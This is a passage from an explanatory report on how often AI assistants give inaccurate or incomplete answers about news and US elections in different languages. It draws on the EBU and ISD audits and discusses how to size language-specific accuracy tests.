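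But language may not be the cause. Each group had its own journalists, who may have been more or less strict despite the EBU's efforts to make their ratings consistent. Broadcasters' websites also differ in how easily an assistant can search them. The EBU warns that it didn't design the research to compare languages. ARD and ZDF both tested the assistants in German, so comparing their rates would give some idea of how much results vary within one language.

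Two answers to the same question show how other conditions can change along with the language. When Radio-Canada asked ChatGPT in French whether Trump was starting a trade war, ChatGPT named Canada and Mexico as the main targets. When the Belgian broadcaster VRT asked Perplexity in Dutch, Perplexity named the European Union. The two broadcasters also used different assistants, were in different countries, and asked for different sources.

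The subject of the question also made a large difference. Excluding sourcing problems, journalists found significant problems in 47% of answers about the rapidly changing death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, but in only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. A benchmark of settled facts would miss most errors about changing facts.

The assistants have improved since the BBC's first round of testing, published in February 2025. Among answers to the BBC's own questions, the share with any significant problem fell from 51% to 37% in the second round. The EBU wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis, but the 2025 results appear to be the latest, so current error rates could be quite different. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the 2025 results in July 2026.

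### Election answers in English and Spanish

A newer audit from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a non-profit research organisation, is better suited to comparing languages. In June 2026, for *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked each of six models 200 questions about voting in ten US states, once in English and once in Spanish, for a total of 2,400 answers. Of the questions, 150 were ordinary ones, such as whether a voter can vote by mail. The other 50 were leading questions based on false or misleading claims about how the states run elections, such as claims about noncitizen voting and the security of voting machines.

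The researchers first used official sources to write a full answer to every ordinary question. A language model then flagged possible errors in the responses, and seven analysts made the final decisions. They also rechecked 25 questions with the largest differences between English and Spanish, to make sure the differences weren't just the result of inconsistent coding.

| Answers to ordinary questions | English | Spanish |
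|---|---|---|
| Accurate and complete | 71% | 55% |
| Outdated or inaccurate | 12% | 18% |

The audit's summary gives the decline in accuracy as "16 percent", but it is 16 percentage points, or 23% relative to the English figure. The decline includes incomplete answers as well as false ones, because the audit counted an answer as accurate only if it was also complete. About 10 of the 16 points come from answers that were correct but left out something a voter needed, such as a deadline or the option of a provisional ballot. The rate of outdated or inaccurate answers, which is closer to a hallucination rate, rose by half, an increase of 6 points.

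Every model did worse in Spanish, but by very different amounts. The table shows the share of accurate and complete answers. The Spanish figures for Grok and Claude come from the published changes, and Gemini's is an estimate from the overall average.

| Model | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | about 63% |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | 50% |
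| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64% | 40% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% | 38% |

A good result in English didn't guarantee a small gap between languages. Gemini was nearly as good as GPT-5.5 in English but lost about three times as many points in Spanish. Someone choosing between the two based on an English test would have little reason to expect this difference.

These differences are approximate because the researchers asked each question only once, and a model can answer differently the next time. The results are also less certain than 900 independent answers per language would be, because the answers came from 150 questions and the models often made the same mistake. De la Fuente and colleagues chose states with recent rule changes and disputes, which probably raised the error rates above those for the whole country. They queried five of the six models through developer interfaces with web search switched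 on, not through the apps that voters use.

The gap almost disappeared on the misleading questions. The models rejected the false claims in 91% of English answers and 89% of Spanish ones. Fact-checkers have covered many of these claims at length, which may explain why the models handled them well in both languages. But a language model graded these answers, and a manual check of a 5% sample found that it was 92% to 100% accurate. Errors in up to 8% of its verdicts could easily hide a difference of a few points.

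An election audit's overall error rate depends heavily on its questions. Forum AI tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok earlier in 2026 and found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of their election answers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). That rate is three times the English rate in the other audit. Comparing two languages within one audit is much safer than comparing a Spanish rate from one audit with an English rate from another.

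### Old rules and missing sources

Many of the wrong answers about elections were once correct. In Arizona, voters used to have five business days after a federal election to fix a problem with the signature on their ballot. For 2026 the deadline is five calendar days, but every model except Gemini gave the old one. In Pennsylvania, a 2025 court ruling bars officials from rejecting a postal ballot just because the date on its envelope is missing or wrong. All six models missed this in at least one language.

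A benchmark that draws its answers from an old copy of Wikipedia would mark such replies correct. Bang and colleagues would classify them as outdated rather than hallucinated, but a voter who follows the old rule may still miss the deadline. Searching alone doesn't solve the problem, since old official pages often stay online beside the new ones.

Models also left out rules they evidently had access to. Utah asks voters to write a four-digit identification number on postal ballots, but officials can check the signature instead if the number is missing. When asked about this rule, models mentioned the signature check in 10 of 12 answers. When asked three broader questions about voting by post, they mentioned the number in only 9 of 36 answers and explained the alternative in only 4 of those. A test of narrow questions would therefore overestimate how well a model advises voters.

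In both audits, English answers were more likely to include links. In the election audit, about 3% of English answers to misleading questions had no links, compared with one in six Spanish answers. On ordinary questions, only a third of the answers without links were complete, and fewer than one in ten of the Spanish ones were. De la Fuente and colleagues think the models probably hadn't searched when they gave no links. If so, some of the Spanish gap may come from how often a model searches, which a developer could change without improving the model's Spanish.

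Their other explanations don't fully agree. In the audit they attribute the gap mostly to omissions, not to missing knowledge. But in an interview summarised by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, de la Fuente suggested that models are less precise in Spanish partly because fewer sources are available. Two results count against a simple shortage of sources. The models cited much the same mix of government, news and other sites in both languages, and Spanish answers were at least as long as English ones. Models could also use English pages to answer in Spanish, but literal translation then caused errors such as confusing polling places with county election offices.

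Georgia's public broadcaster had a similar problem in the news audit. It had asked the assistants to use its own website, but most answers relied on English-language summaries. Readers can therefore get an answer in Georgian without realising that it depends on English reporting.

An audit alone can't show whether poor Spanish answers come from the search or from the model. Researchers could test this by saving the pages the model finds for each question in English and in Spanish, then swapping them. If the Spanish answers become as complete as the English ones when the model reads the pages from the English search, the search caused the gap. If they are still incomplete, the model is losing details as it reads or writes. Running both versions several times would also show how much of the difference is chance.

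### Fluent answers that are wrong

Users who can't judge an answer's content may rely on how well it reads. Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots* describes research in which users rated an eloquent system that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct information. This suggests that good writing can make up for incorrect information in users' ratings. Because the systems differed in both style and accuracy, the result doesn't show that users can't tell true answers from false ones. They may have noticed some of the errors and still rated the system highly for its style.

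In a study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar, people were less suspicious of a chatbot when it was more conversational, even if what it told them was "ridiculously wrong" (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). Tools for checking the answers made people more sceptical. This makes the missing links in Spanish and other languages more worrying, because those users have less to check an answer against.

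Assistants seldom warn users by declining to answer. In the news audit, they refused 17 of 3,113 questions (0.5%), down from 3% in the BBC's first round. Broken grammar can also be an unintended warning, because it gives a Fon speaker reason to doubt the answer. A Danish speaker who gets a polished answer may have no such reason.

The risk is probably greatest in languages where a model writes well but has little knowledge, and language-specific tuning can create this combination. Elhady and colleagues found that models that had become equally good at predicting text in a new language differed in how well they did tasks in it. A developer who judges a tuned model by how natural it sounds could release one that people trust more but that is wrong as often as before. The developer can detect this only by measuring accuracy in that language.

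### How many questions each language needs

An average across languages can hide a serious problem in one of them. If a model has a hallucination rate of 10% in 19 languages and 40% in another, the average is 11.5%. Weighting by number of users would usually hide the problem further, because the worst results tend to be in languages with fewer users.

The obvious objection to testing every language separately is the cost. To compare two languages with true hallucination rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of questions needed in each is roughly

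*n* = [1.96 √(2*m*(1 − *m*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *m* is the average of the two rates. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 give the test a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The formula assumes different questions in each language and one answer to each.

| True rates in the two languages | Questions needed per language |
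|---|---|
| 10% and 40% | about 30 |
| 10% and 25% | about 100 |
| 10% and 20% | about 200 |
| 15% and 20% | about 900 |
| 10% and 12% | about 3,800 |

Testing 20 languages with 900 questions each means checking 18,000 answers for every model. At five minutes per answer, this would take a person 1,500 hours, and the work has to be repeated when the model changes. Judge models are cheaper, but as earlier sections explained, they can be stricter in one language than in another.

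A developer could also manage with fewer answers, because the table shows that large differences can be detected with few questions. They could start with 100 questions in each of the 20 languages, enough to find a language with a rate of 25% when the others are at 10%. They could then ask 900 new questions in each of the three languages that look worst and in one more for comparison. The total is 5,600 answers, less than a third of 18,000. The second round is necessary because comparing 19 languages with English would produce about one false alarm on average even if all 20 were equally good. This approach would miss many smaller differences, such as 15% against 20%, but it would rarely miss a language at 40%.

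By the same formula, two groups of 120 answers, like those in the EBU audit, are enough to reliably distinguish a rate of 20% from one of about 36%, but not from 25%. The broadcasters' results are therefore strong evidence about the assistants overall, but much weaker evidence about how they perform in Lithuanian or Czech.

### Translated questions or local ones

Developers with a limited budget also have to decide which questions to pay for. Translated questions have a statistical advantage, because researchers can compare a model's answers to the same question in both languages. Suppose a model gets 10% of the questions wrong in both languages, 5% wrong only in the first and 10% wrong only in the second. The rates are again 15% and 20%, but detecting the difference now takes about 470 questions instead of 900. The saving grows as the errors overlap more.

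Translated questions have the drawbacks described earlier, mainly mistranslations and a lack of local subjects. Locally written questions avoid both but take more work to prepare, because someone who knows the country has to write the correct answers and keep them up to date. The election audit needed 150 answers based on official sites, about rules that a court or legislature could change at any time.

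The EBU used both kinds. All the broadcasters asked the 30 shared questions, and some added their own on national issues. The published percentages come almost entirely from the shared questions, while the local ones supplied examples. In one example, the Italian broadcaster Rai asked about the recovery of a sunken yacht, and Copilot's answer left out a diver's death, which had delayed the work by weeks. A list of international news questions would probably not include that story.

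With a budget for 900 answers in a language, a reasonable split might be 470 translated questions and 430 local ones. Under the assumptions above, the translated questions could detect a 5-point gap with English. The local questions would estimate the hallucination rate on local subjects to within about 3 or 4 points if the true rate is near 15%. Using all 900 on translated questions would measure the language gap more precisely but could fail to reveal that a model knows nothing about local law.

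A third option is to write the questions locally and then translate them into English, as Ko and colleagues did in Korean. The election audit had a similar advantage because it asked about the same local rules in both languages. When asked whether people could vote by mail in a given state, the models gave accurate and complete answers 77% of the time in English but only 42% of the time in Spanish. A difference in local knowledge therefore can't explain the gap unless the models could use that knowledge only in English.

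### What developers and broadcasters are doing

The EBU wants developers to publish their results regularly by language and market, and it has released a guide to the errors they should look for. These figures would be more useful than a single multilingual score, like the one Anthropic reports for ECLeKTic across 12 languages combined. The EBU and its members are also pressing European and national regulators to enforce existing laws on information integrity and digital services. Advanced Television reported that they called for enforceable rules on the accuracy of AI-generated news at a United Nations event in Geneva in July 2026.

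OpenAI has given ChatGPT a better source for voting information. According to an October 20, 2026 update to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), ChatGPT now receives this information from Democracy Works, an organisation that compiles it with state and local officials and tracks changes. The information is available in the United States "across languages".

This should help with outdated deadlines in Spanish as well as English, because answers in both languages can draw on the same current data. It may help less with omissions if the model has the details but leaves them out when it writes in Spanish. De la Fuente and colleagues collected their answers four months before the update, so repeating their questions now would be a useful test. If the Spanish answers are now current but still incomplete, better sources have fixed only part of the problem.

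They also recommend that developers keep working with election experts between major national elections and require answers in other languages to be as complete as those in English. Local elections are harder for an assistant in any language because fewer people write about them and fewer outsiders check the answers.
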